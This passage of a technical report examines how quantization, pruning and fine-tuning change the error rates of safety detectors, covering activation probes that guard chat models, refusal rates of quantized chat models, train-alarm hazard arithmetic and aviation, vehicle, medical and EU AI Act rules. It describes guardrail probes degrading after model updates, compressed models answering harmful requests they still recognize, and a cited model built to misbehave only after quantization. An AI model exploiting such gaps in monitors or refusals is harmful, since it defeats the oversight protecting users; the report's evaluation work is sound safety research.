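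Probes take little compute because the chat model already computes the activations they use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites work by Kramár and colleagues that informed the use of probes against misuse in Google's Gemini.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes keep working when engineers change the chat model. The chat models were Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Duan trained probes for four tasks:

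- recognizing harmful requests
- recognizing personal information
- recognizing high-stakes situations, using artificial examples
- telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them

For each task, Duan trained five probes on each of six layers, using the original model's activations. Duan then quantized or fine-tuned the chat model and ran the unchanged probes on its new activations.

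The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Engineers can later merge these matrices into the weights. QLoRA does the same on a model with 4-bit weights.

| Change to the chat model | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (LLM.int8) or 4-bit (NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
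| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan regards a probe as unusable if its AUROC is below 0.70. No probe was unusable in any of the 840 comparisons with a quantized model, and the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 16 of them. QLoRA was the most damaging change, although its 4-bit format, NF4, did little harm by itself.

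Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what a model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. The information that the probes needed usually remained after fine-tuning. In 42 cases, training a new probe on the changed activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

A repair that needed no labels also worked well. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new chat models and fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a separate set of 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair. With this map, each one either regained at least half of its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70.

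Two other studies had results similar to Duan's for 8-bit quantization. *Silent Alarm* (2026) measured how well the internal signals of six models separate dangerous prompts from safe ones. At 8 bits, the AUROC changed by less than 0.011 in every model, but the effects at 4 bits varied much more. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that 8-bit and 4-bit quantization changed the separation between dangerous and safe prompts by at most 4.4% in Llama 3.1 8B.

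Duan's 840 comparisons cover seven quantized models, two based on Gemma and five on Qwen, with 120 comparisons for each. Many use the same test prompts and differ only in the layer or the sample used to train the probe, so the evidence is narrower than the total makes it look. Duan recommends quick checks after quantization because a few probes did lose accuracy.

### Why simulated drift looked so much worse

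Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a far more alarming conclusion in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from the activations of two small Qwen models, scaling each activation vector to length 1. They then disturbed the activations artificially, rather than quantizing or updating either model. For instance, they added random noise, which they say simulates training noise or quantization errors.

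Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing. Sahoo and colleagues equate this noise with a rotation of about 1°. But 0.02 is the noise in each single activation, and the smaller model has 896 of them. The total length of the noise is therefore

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

This noise is 60% as long as the activations and turns them by about 31°. Noise about 34 times smaller would turn them by 1°. Sahoo and colleagues also report that the AUROC fell by less than 5% at noise levels below 0.01, and a level of 0.01 corresponds to a rotation of about 17°. On this reading, the classifier withstood fairly large disturbances and failed only under very large ones, which is much easier to reconcile with Duan's results.

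They report that the AUROC also collapsed when they added the same fixed vector to the activations of every comment. This is hard to explain, because adding the vector should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and hardly affect the AUROC.

Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may cause different kinds of drift, and they list how large drift is in practice as an open question. Duan's measurements on real quantized models are better evidence of what compression does. The simulation still shows that an operator who watched only the average confidence could easily overlook a failure. When the classifier was close to guessing, its average confidence had only fallen from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 80%.

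### What happens at the probe's old threshold

Duan's study does not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, and the AUROC cannot replace it because shifting all scores by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged. The study does report detection rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but these measures use a new threshold for each set of scores. The published figures also combine the effects of quantization and fine-tuning. For the probes that recognize harmful requests, the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points, although the median AUROC fell by only 0.024.

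Duan's test sets are also too small to measure strict operating points well. Most have about 150 harmless prompts or fewer, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

False-alarm rates can change substantially even when AUROC is as stable as Duan's. When Shire and Kim kept a probe's threshold fixed through ordinary model updates, its false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, while no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. These updates were new releases and further training, so the result doesn't show how often quantization would cause such a rise.

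The most direct evidence on compression comes from a study that Shire and Kim summarize without giving figures. The study applied an unchanged probe for harmful requests to compressed chat models. Under 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four neighboring weights to zero, the probe flagged fewer prompts at its original threshold. This drop could reflect fewer false alarms, more misses or both.

A lower flag rate would fit the earlier finding that pruning can shrink a network's activations. The study also tested subtracting the compressed model's own average activations before applying the probe. This corrects a shift shared by all prompts, but not a loss of separation between harmful and harmless ones.

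### Refusal as a built-in decision

A chat model that refuses harmful requests is also a kind of detector. Its detection rate is the share of harmful requests it refuses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. It has no explicit threshold to adjust. Whether it refuses depends on how likely a refusal is compared with an answer, and compression changes those probabilities.

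Kadadekar (2026) asked in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* whether engineers can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes good answers. The study covers 51 versions of six chat models with up to 7 billion weights. Most versions use GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers at various bit-widths. The others use AWQ or GPTQ, two methods of rounding weights to 4 bits.

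Kadadekar looked for versions that would pass a test of quality alone. In nine versions, the quality score improved or fell by at most 2 percentage points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A tenth version narrowly missed the limit on quality. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

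| Model | Version | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2-bit GGUF | −2.1 | −11.4 |
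| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

This table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two others, both based on the smaller Qwen model, lost quality as well as refusing less often, so a quality test would have caught them.

The quality scores did not consistently indicate safety. Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every one the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others.

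Bit-width was a poor predictor here too. When a language model judged the answers, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF version, but by up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. Rounding alone may not have caused the largest changes. It rarely improves a model's answers, so a gain of 8 points in quality suggests that something else, such as the prompt format or the software, may also have changed.

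### How reliable are the refusal measurements?

Many studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". Abbas and colleagues show how this can distort a comparison. Their first detector missed refusals that were written with a curly apostrophe or came after a long introduction. If quantization changes how a model phrases its refusals, a study that uses such a detector can report a fall in refusals that didn't happen.

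Kadadekar found this kind of change in wording in the versions that lost the most refusals, whose remaining refusals were longer and began in more varied ways. But the large losses do not appear to be an artifact of wording, because they also appeared when a language model judged the answers. Using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did not change the classification of any of the ten versions in the table, though neither judge was human.

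Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights on 520 harmful requests and checked the results against labels from two people. Using an improved phrase detector, they found that 4-bit NF4 quantization lowered the refusal rate by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Correcting for the human labels reduced this estimate to 3.6 points. The share of requests that received a harmful answer rose by less, 2.6 points, because some answers that are not refusals are also not harmful.

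Results varied widely between models. The detector measured an 18.5-point fall in SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate. That model stopped refusing about 121 of the 520 requests and began refusing about 25 others. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B changed by only 0.4 points, whereas it fell by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of the same model. The quantization methods, software and prompts may all have contributed to that difference.

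Other results also depend on the method and the model. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared two 4-bit formats on one model, using a guard model to judge its answers. With NF4, the share of answers flagged by the guard rose by 2.9 percentage points in one run, while evenly spaced 4-bit weights produced no detectable change. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that five medical and general models still refused harmful medical requests after 8-bit GPTQ quantization, but that the effects of 4-bit quantization varied between models. Abbas and colleagues report that *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization had little effect on the safety of most models.

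The refusal rate for harmful requests measures detection but not false alarms. If a compressed model refuses fewer harmful requests, it may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or it may have become more willing to answer everything, in which case false refusals would fall too. Engineers need to test harmless requests as well, especially ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

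### Recognizing a harmful request without refusing it

A compressed model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Kadadekar compared activations for harmful and harmless requests to find the direction that separates them. In every AWQ and GPTQ version, this direction stayed almost the same as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even where refusals had collapsed. A probe that relies on this direction might therefore still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

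*Silent Alarm* offers a possible explanation. In one 4-bit Qwen model, words associated with compliance gained strength on dangerous prompts, while words associated with safety did not lose any. This narrowed the margin between refusing and answering.

The compression study summarized by Shire and Kim concludes that a probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that no longer refuses the requests the probe recognizes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Latent Safety Probes* that recognizing harmful requests is not evidence of safe behavior, and that a probe meant to assess behavior has to predict the model's responses. Engineers who compress a chat model therefore have to test its refusals separately from the probe, and test the probe at the threshold they will use.

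## Why does a shifted error rate matter when the risk assessment is fixed?

A risk assessment estimates how often a system will cause harm. Regulators and customers accept the system because that estimate is below an agreed limit. For an alarm, the estimate depends on the miss rate and the false-positive rate that engineers measured on the reference model. If compression changes either rate, the assessment still uses the old one, so its estimate no longer matches the risk of the system in service.

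### From error rates to a hazard figure

Consider a train whose detector is faster and stricter than the camera network. All the numbers in this example are invented. An obstacle appears on the track once per 1,000 hours of operation, and the detector misses 1% of obstacles. A LiDAR can also brake the train, but it fails once in 100 times. A collision happens only if an obstacle appears, the detector misses it and the LiDAR fails, so the collision rate is

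1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

Suppose the railway agreed with its regulator on a limit of 1 collision in 10 million hours. After compression, the detector misses 3% of obstacles, and the collision rate triples to 3 in 10 million hours. To meet the limit with the compressed detector, the railway would need a LiDAR that fails only once in 300 times.

Because the rates multiply, the collision rate changes by the same factor as the miss rate, however small the miss rate was. A rise in the miss rate from 0.01% to 0.03% would triple the collision rate.

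Limits of this size are common in aviation. For large airplanes, European certification guidance allows a "hazardous" failure at most once in 10 million flight hours on average, and a "catastrophic" one at most once in a billion.

The multiplication assumes that the LiDAR is no more likely to fail on the obstacles that the detector misses. Suppose instead that all the extra misses happen in fog, where the LiDAR fails one time in ten. The collision rate is then

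1/1,000 × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.1) = 2.1 in a million per hour

That is 21 times the limit, although the miss rate has only tripled. In some of the experiments described earlier, compression did more damage on noisy or foggy images than on ordinary ones, so engineers need to know under what conditions the new misses occur.

### How false alarms add to the hazard

The same detector examines ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it produces 0.36 false alarms an hour, or one about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. If compression raises the rate to 0.004%, an increase of three false alarms per 100,000 images, the detector produces 1.44 false alarms an hour, or one every 42 minutes.

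If the alarm brakes the train directly, false alarms cause delays and needless emergency stops. If it warns a driver, who then has to brake, the risk also depends on how the driver reacts. Real obstacles appear once per 1,000 hours, so the driver used to hear about 360 false alarms for each real one and now hears more than 1,400.

Suppose the driver begins to ignore 2% of the real alarms. The detector still misses only 1% of obstacles, but the share that gets no response is now

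0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

This has the same effect on the collision rate as tripling the miss rate. The 2% is invented, and the real figure would depend on the driver, the sound of the alarm and the consequences of ignoring it. Still, a risk assessment that assumes a constant human response can become wrong even if only the false-positive rate changes.

### Errors that repeat from image to image

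These hourly figures count images, but consecutive images from a moving train look similar, so errors tend to come in runs. The 0.36 flagged images an hour might be one burst of 36 images every 100 hours. A plastic sheet flapping beside the track for a few seconds could cause such a burst, and the driver would hear it as one long alarm.

A fourfold increase in flagged images can then mean more bursts or longer ones. If compression makes the detector react to new kinds of scene, there may be one burst every 25 hours instead of every 100. If it only lengthens the existing bursts, there is still one every 100 hours, but each lasts about 14 seconds instead of 4.

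Designers often require several flagged images in a row before the alarm sounds. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would make false alarms extremely rare, and a fourfold rise in the false-positive rate would multiply the number of false alarms by 64. When false positives come in bursts of 36 images, the requirement prevents almost no false alarms.

Misses also tend to repeat across images of the same obstacle. A gray pallet that scores just below the threshold in one image will probably do so in the next. The compressed model uses the same rounded weights for every image, so a rounding error that lowers the pallet's score in one image is likely to lower it in the others. If the pallet is visible for three seconds, or 30 images, and the detector misses 20% of single images, the chance of missing it in all 30 would be less than one in a billion billion only if the misses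 were independent. The 1% in the hazard calculation therefore has to be the share of obstacles missed, which engineers can't work out from the share of images missed.

### Where compression falls in EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed guidance on moving a trained network to the computer that will run it. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets objectives for companies applying for approval. EASA describes these as a first usable set until formal rules exist.

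The concept paper distinguishes the "trained model" from the "inference model", which runs on the target platform. If engineers compress a network after training it, the trained model is the reference model and the inference model is the compressed model. The table lists the main objectives, and its last column gives what they would probably mean for a compressed alarm network. That column is this report's interpretation, not EASA's text.

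| Objective | What EASA asks of the applicant | Likely meaning for a compressed alarm network |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Set tolerances for comparing the two models' outputs | Limit score changes near the threshold |
| IMP-04 | Identify each transformation after training and validate its effects | Record the bit-widths, range-setting data and conversion software |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has harmed the model's defined properties | Include the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold among those properties |
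| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training and verification platforms | Run the same compressed network on the graphics card and on the chip |
| IMP-08 | Measure the inference model's performance on the test set and report it to the safety assessment | Recalculate the hazard figure with the new rates |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify stability under small disturbances and robustness in adverse conditions | Repeat the tests with noise, fog and rare obstacles |
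| IMP-11 | Test the integrated component on the target platform and with its sensors | Count alarms from the complete system |

EASA allows an optimization at the implementation stage only if it does not affect the trained model's behavior or performance, given the tolerances set under IMP-01. Examples include the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers. An optimization that does affect either goes back to the learning process under objective LM-06, which gives pruning and quantization as examples.

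Quantization can therefore count as either implementation or part of the learning process, depending on how much it changes the outputs. A 16-bit version that keeps every score within tolerance would probably count as implementation. An 8-bit version that changes the false-positive rate beyond tolerance would return to the learning process, where the applicant would have to verify it as a trained model. Quantization-aware training and pruning with retraining would be part of the learning process from the start, because both continue the training.

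A tolerance expressed as lost accuracy would be too loose for an alarm. In the earlier bell-curve example, false alarms almost doubled while accuracy changed by only 0.07 percentage points.

EASA notes that existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors and other AI accelerators. Compressing a network to fit on one of these chips may solve a memory problem but leave the applicant with hardware that is harder to approve.

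### Compressing a system that already has approval

EASA also considers what an applicant must repeat after changing an approved system. If the system moves to a new inference platform, for example, the applicant must again meet all the implementation and verification objectives, from IMP-01 to IMP-11. Most of the learning objectives carry over, so the applicant can reuse the earlier evidence about training and test data.

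A company that wants to quantize an approved network for a smaller chip may not be able to use this shortcut. EASA introduces these cases with a note that "modifications to previously developed models is not warranted". The wording is awkward, but it probably means that the shortcut applies only to models that stay the same, and quantization rounds the network's weights.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that prior certification does not automatically carry over to a new platform. The applicant first has to analyze the impact of the change and decide which objectives to reassess. For a change in number format, that analysis would need scores from both versions of the network.

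*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, explains that engineers often derive performance guarantees from the trained model, but a guarantee is useful only if it still holds after the model is transferred to the operational platform. The development platform matters too, because its effects go beyond writing and compiling the code.

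### An error budget for the target computer

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), by Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French research center ONERA, addresses this concern with a calculation. They consider the model's semantics preserved if the target version still satisfies the properties required of the trained model, even if its outputs differ slightly.

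The method begins with the gap between the trained model's performance and the requirement. One of the networks estimates a helicopter's weight with a mean absolute error of 0.053 in normalized units, and the requirement is at most 0.07. If no output of the target version differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, the target version must also meet the requirement.

The engineers repeat this calculation for each performance measure and keep the smallest allowance. For the weight estimator, R², the share of variation in the true values that the model explains, gave the smallest allowance. The trained model reached 0.841 and needed at least 0.83, which left an allowance of 0.008 per output.

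There are then two separate checks. The first uses labelled test data to show that the trained model meets its requirements with enough margin. The second compares the outputs of the two versions and needs no labels.

The table shows results for the weight estimator and a second network that estimates loads on the aircraft. Each error is the largest difference from the trained model's outputs on the test inputs.

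| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load estimator (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | under 0.000001, pass | under 0.000001, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16 (shortened 32-bit format) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
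| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two of the load estimator's errors are listed as 0.01 but count as failures, although the limit is 0.015. The published figures have only one significant digit, so they may have been truncated from values above the limit.

The experiments did not include 8-bit integers, but the 10-bit versions of both networks failed the check, so 8-bit versions made in the same way would almost certainly fail too. They might still meet the original requirements, because the check limits the largest single error, while R² depends on all the errors together. The method is therefore safe but can reject acceptable models.

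Both networks predict quantities, so neither has an alarm threshold. For classifiers, Valot, Fabre and colleagues suggest adding errors of increasing size to the logits and recording the lowest accuracy that results. The engineers can then find the largest error that still gives acceptable accuracy.

For an alarm, the natural adaptation would replace accuracy with the miss rate and the false-positive rate. In the earlier bell-curve example, lowering the logits by 0.2 raised the camera network's miss rate from 5% to 7.4%. If the risk assessment allowed a miss rate of 7.4%, errors could lower the logits by up to 0.2. If it allowed a false-positive rate of 0.15% instead of the measured 0.1%, errors could raise them by only about 0.12. A single limit for errors in both directions would therefore have to be about 0.12.

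A budget checked on test images may not hold for every image in service. Valot, Fabre and colleagues suggest future work could prove a bound or limit the probability of exceeding the budget. They also warn that EASA's IMP-08, which relies on the test set, may not be enough to verify an implementation.

### Requiring identical outputs

A year later, the same group took a stricter approach to the weight estimator. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) require the deployed model's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. They measure performance once, on the trained model, and count that result as valid for the model on the aircraft's computer.

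They compared nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format with the trained model. Eight gave identical outputs on the test set, including all the 16-bit integer versions. The ninth, a 32-bit version, differed because its compiler used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding step. A stricter compiler setting fixed this.

The 16-bit integer result seems to conflict with the earlier paper, which found small differences between 16-bit integer and 32-bit outputs. This is probably because the trained model used for comparison already ran in the same 16-bit format, though Valot and colleagues don't say so. If so, the test shows that different computers can reproduce a quantized model exactly, but not that quantization left the original model unchanged.

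Integer arithmetic can make exact reproduction easier because integer sums aren't rounded. Unlike floating-point sums, they don't depend on the order of addition, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Engineers still have to make sure that each chip rounds the same way when it converts the sums back to 8 bits.

The paper also describes an optimization that changes the model. The engineers replaced two functions inside the network with simpler ones that run faster and keep the values within fixed limits. Because this can reduce accuracy, they propose training the model further until it meets its requirement again. Compression with retraining would work the same way, and other computers would then have to reproduce the retrained network.

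### Aviation standards are still in draft

The concept paper is meant to prepare for an industry standard and binding rules, neither of which was complete in early December 2026. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States because two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are writing it together.

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) describes the standard's main objective for implementation as preserving the trained model's semantics on the final hardware, and interprets this as exact reproduction. The error budget described above is a later attempt to relax that condition.

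The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the target publication date was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. A companion document on use cases should follow in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will also be limited to assurance levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. In aviation, each component gets a level from A to D based on how serious its failure could be, with A for the most serious.

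EASA's rules are at a similar stage. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated November 10, 2025, and the proposed third issue of its concept paper is dated June 3, 2026 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The objectives in the table above may therefore change before they become binding.

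The US Federal Aviation Administration is handling the certification of machine learning case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

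### Road vehicles

The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a step below a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components whose insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors could make a vehicle behave unsafely. It addresses safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in operation.

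The specification builds on the older standards ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. When a quantized pedestrian detector misses more people, the chip is still computing exactly what the engineers loaded onto it, so the extra misses would most naturally count as insufficient outputs rather than malfunctions.

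By inference, the safety requirements should apply to the compressed detector, and engineers should test that version against them. If they compress it after release, ISO 26262's change management process would require them to analyze how the change affects safety. The standard also requires confidence in software tools that could introduce errors. A program that quantizes networks could introduce them, for example by choosing a range that clips important activations.

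### Medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer usually has to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, the agency can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The agency's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the agreed procedure and the results meet the agreed criteria.

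Compression seems to suit such a plan, because a manufacturer can specify the method and the tests beforehand. For example, a manufacturer whose network detects anemia from photographs of the eye could plan an 8-bit version for a handheld device. The plan could limit the miss rate at the device's threshold, overall and for important groups of patients. A criterion based only on AUROC would be risky, because in the anemia study described earlier, the 4-bit network detected only 1% of cases while its AUROC was still above chance.

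A plan for general "performance improvements" would probably not cover compression, because compression is meant to save memory or power. The manufacturer would have to name compression in the plan.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose.

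The definition does not mention compression, but compressing a network before the first assessment probably does not count as a modification. Compression after release could count as one if it affects compliance, for instance by making the system less accurate than the provider declared. A provider who included a specific compressed version in the original assessment would probably have a good argument that the change was planned.

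The rule could also affect customers, because a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. If a gas supplier bought a leak detector and quantized it to run on cheaper sensors, the supplier might become responsible for the conformity assessment.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date these requirements would start to apply to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include safety components in gas supply and road traffic. For AI in regulated products, the date was August 2, 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

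The Act applies to aircraft, trains and cars less directly, through changes to the laws that already govern them. For aviation, EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements. A railway that compressed the camera network would therefore check railway law first. The Act's definition would be only a rough guide to how regulators think about such changes.

### Certify the compressed model or argue equivalence?

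Engineers can compress the network first and gather all their safety evidence on the compressed version, or they can certify the reference model and argue that the compressed version is close enough for the same evidence to apply. Valot, Fabre and colleagues explain that traditional avionics practice allows either. Engineers verify requirements on the target computer unless they can justify relying on results from another environment.

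Certifying the final version means that the miss rate and false-positive rate in the risk assessment come from the network that will be in service, so nobody has to predict how rounding errors will affect the scores. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant can also skip the platform comparison in IMP-07 if they verify all the model's properties on the target platform.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes development processes over evaluation of the deployed system. The agency expects applicants to define requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

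The drawback is that each new chip, bit-width or compression method produces another final version to test. The evidence that is hardest to repeat, such as months of trial runs on real track, may also be the most valuable. If the engineers recorded the camera images, they can replay them through the compressed network, but a replay can't show how drivers would have responded to the compressed network's alarms.

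An equivalence argument, which compares the compressed model's outputs with the original's, avoids much of this repetition. The comparison needs no labels, so engineers can run it on large amounts of ordinary footage. The argument works best when the outputs are identical or nearly identical, as with the 16-bit versions of the helicopter networks.

Setting a tolerance for how many decisions may change works much less well for stronger compression. In the experiments described earlier, 8-bit rounding sometimes changed more than 1% of decisions while accuracy stayed the same. A tolerance wide enough to accept such a network might also allow the miss rate to triple. With a tighter tolerance, the network would be rejected, and the engineers would have to measure its error rates anyway.

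Engineers can also use the two approaches in sequence. They can compress the network early, set the threshold and gather the safety evidence on the compressed version, and make that version the new reference. They can then use exact reproduction to transfer the evidence to other chips. This is probably the best choice when the hardware is known from the start. If the owner of an approved system later wants to compress it, equivalence is worth trying for mild changes such as 16-bit arithmetic. For 8-bit quantization or pruning, the owner should expect to measure the error rates again and recalculate the hazard figure.

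## How can testing show that a compressed classifier still meets its limits?

A test can show with a stated confidence that a compressed model's error rates are below the limits in the risk assessment, though it cannot determine the exact rates. The lowest limit it can confirm depends mainly on how many independent inputs the engineers have.

### The order of the test

Engineers can test a compressed network in five steps:

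1. Before seeing any results, write down the highest acceptable miss rate and false-positive rate, the confidence level, and the groups of hazards to examine separately.
2. Freeze the compressed file. Record its checksum (a code that changes if the file changes), the conversion software, the range-setting data and the threshold.
3. Run that file on the target hardware, with the same software and image preparation as in service.
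4. Count false alarms and misses at the old threshold.
5. Compare the decisions with the reference model's, image by image, and calculate the error rates for each hazard group.

The limits come from the risk assessment. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson recommend tests that reflect how the system will be used. For a self-driving car, they consider changes in the weather more meaningful than changes in image contrast.

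Meeting a limit chosen after the test is much weaker evidence, because engineers can pick one that the model already meets. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows compressed models to be up to 3 percentage points worse, but discloses that the researchers set this margin after seeing the data. Khan and Tiwari avoided the problem by writing down ten predictions before their experiments on Laya and reporting which ones failed.

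Engineers first test the compressed model at the old threshold because the approved system uses it. If the model doesn't meet its limits at that threshold, a different one may help, but the engineers then need fresh images to test the new threshold.

### Testing on the target chip

Engineers often simulate quantization in floating-point arithmetic on a graphics card. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats this simulation mainly as a check of the algorithm. On a real integer chip, the result also depends on how the chip rounds its sums back to 8 bits.

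Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit image classifier, with identical scales, on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer routines made the same decision on all 1,000 test images. Four pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965 images, although accuracy stayed about the same. With the 32-bit version, every pair agreed on all the images.

This classifier chose among 1,000 categories, so it probably had more near ties than an alarm would. The result still matters for vehicles in which two different computers check each other, because their outputs could differ even when neither is faulty.

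*Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) found closer agreement in language models, where simulated and real 4-bit arithmetic matched within statistical error in 29 of 30 comparisons. But the study measured the average quality of predictions over many tokens, and individual changes can cancel out in an average.

Running a compressed network on a chip can cause large failures that a simulation would miss. When Shin gave a Qualcomm chip a network that was already quantized, the chip did not use the quantization scales supplied with it. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, but the software reported no error. Quantizing the network with Qualcomm's own tools brought accuracy back to 73.5%. Even a short test on the device would have exposed the fault.

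The surrounding software also affects results. In another of Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping the images changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for quantization. In a third case, a program listed the graphics processor as available but ran the network on the CPU without warning. This showed in the running time, which was 11.8 milliseconds instead of 0.4.

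*Qu-ANTI-zation*, by Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, showed that someone can build a model that misbehaves only after quantization, so testing the reference model is not enough.

### How many images does a clean result need?

Suppose the engineers run the compressed camera network on n independent images of clear track and get no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, so

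n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Images needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a compressed classifier makes no errors in about 3/p independent test cases, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below p. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

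Stricter limits require many more test images. The earlier target of one needless braking in 10,000 hours required a false-positive rate of about one in 36 million if every flagged image stopped the train. Confirming that rate would take about 108 million independent images without a false alarm, or 30,000 hours of track footage at one image per second.

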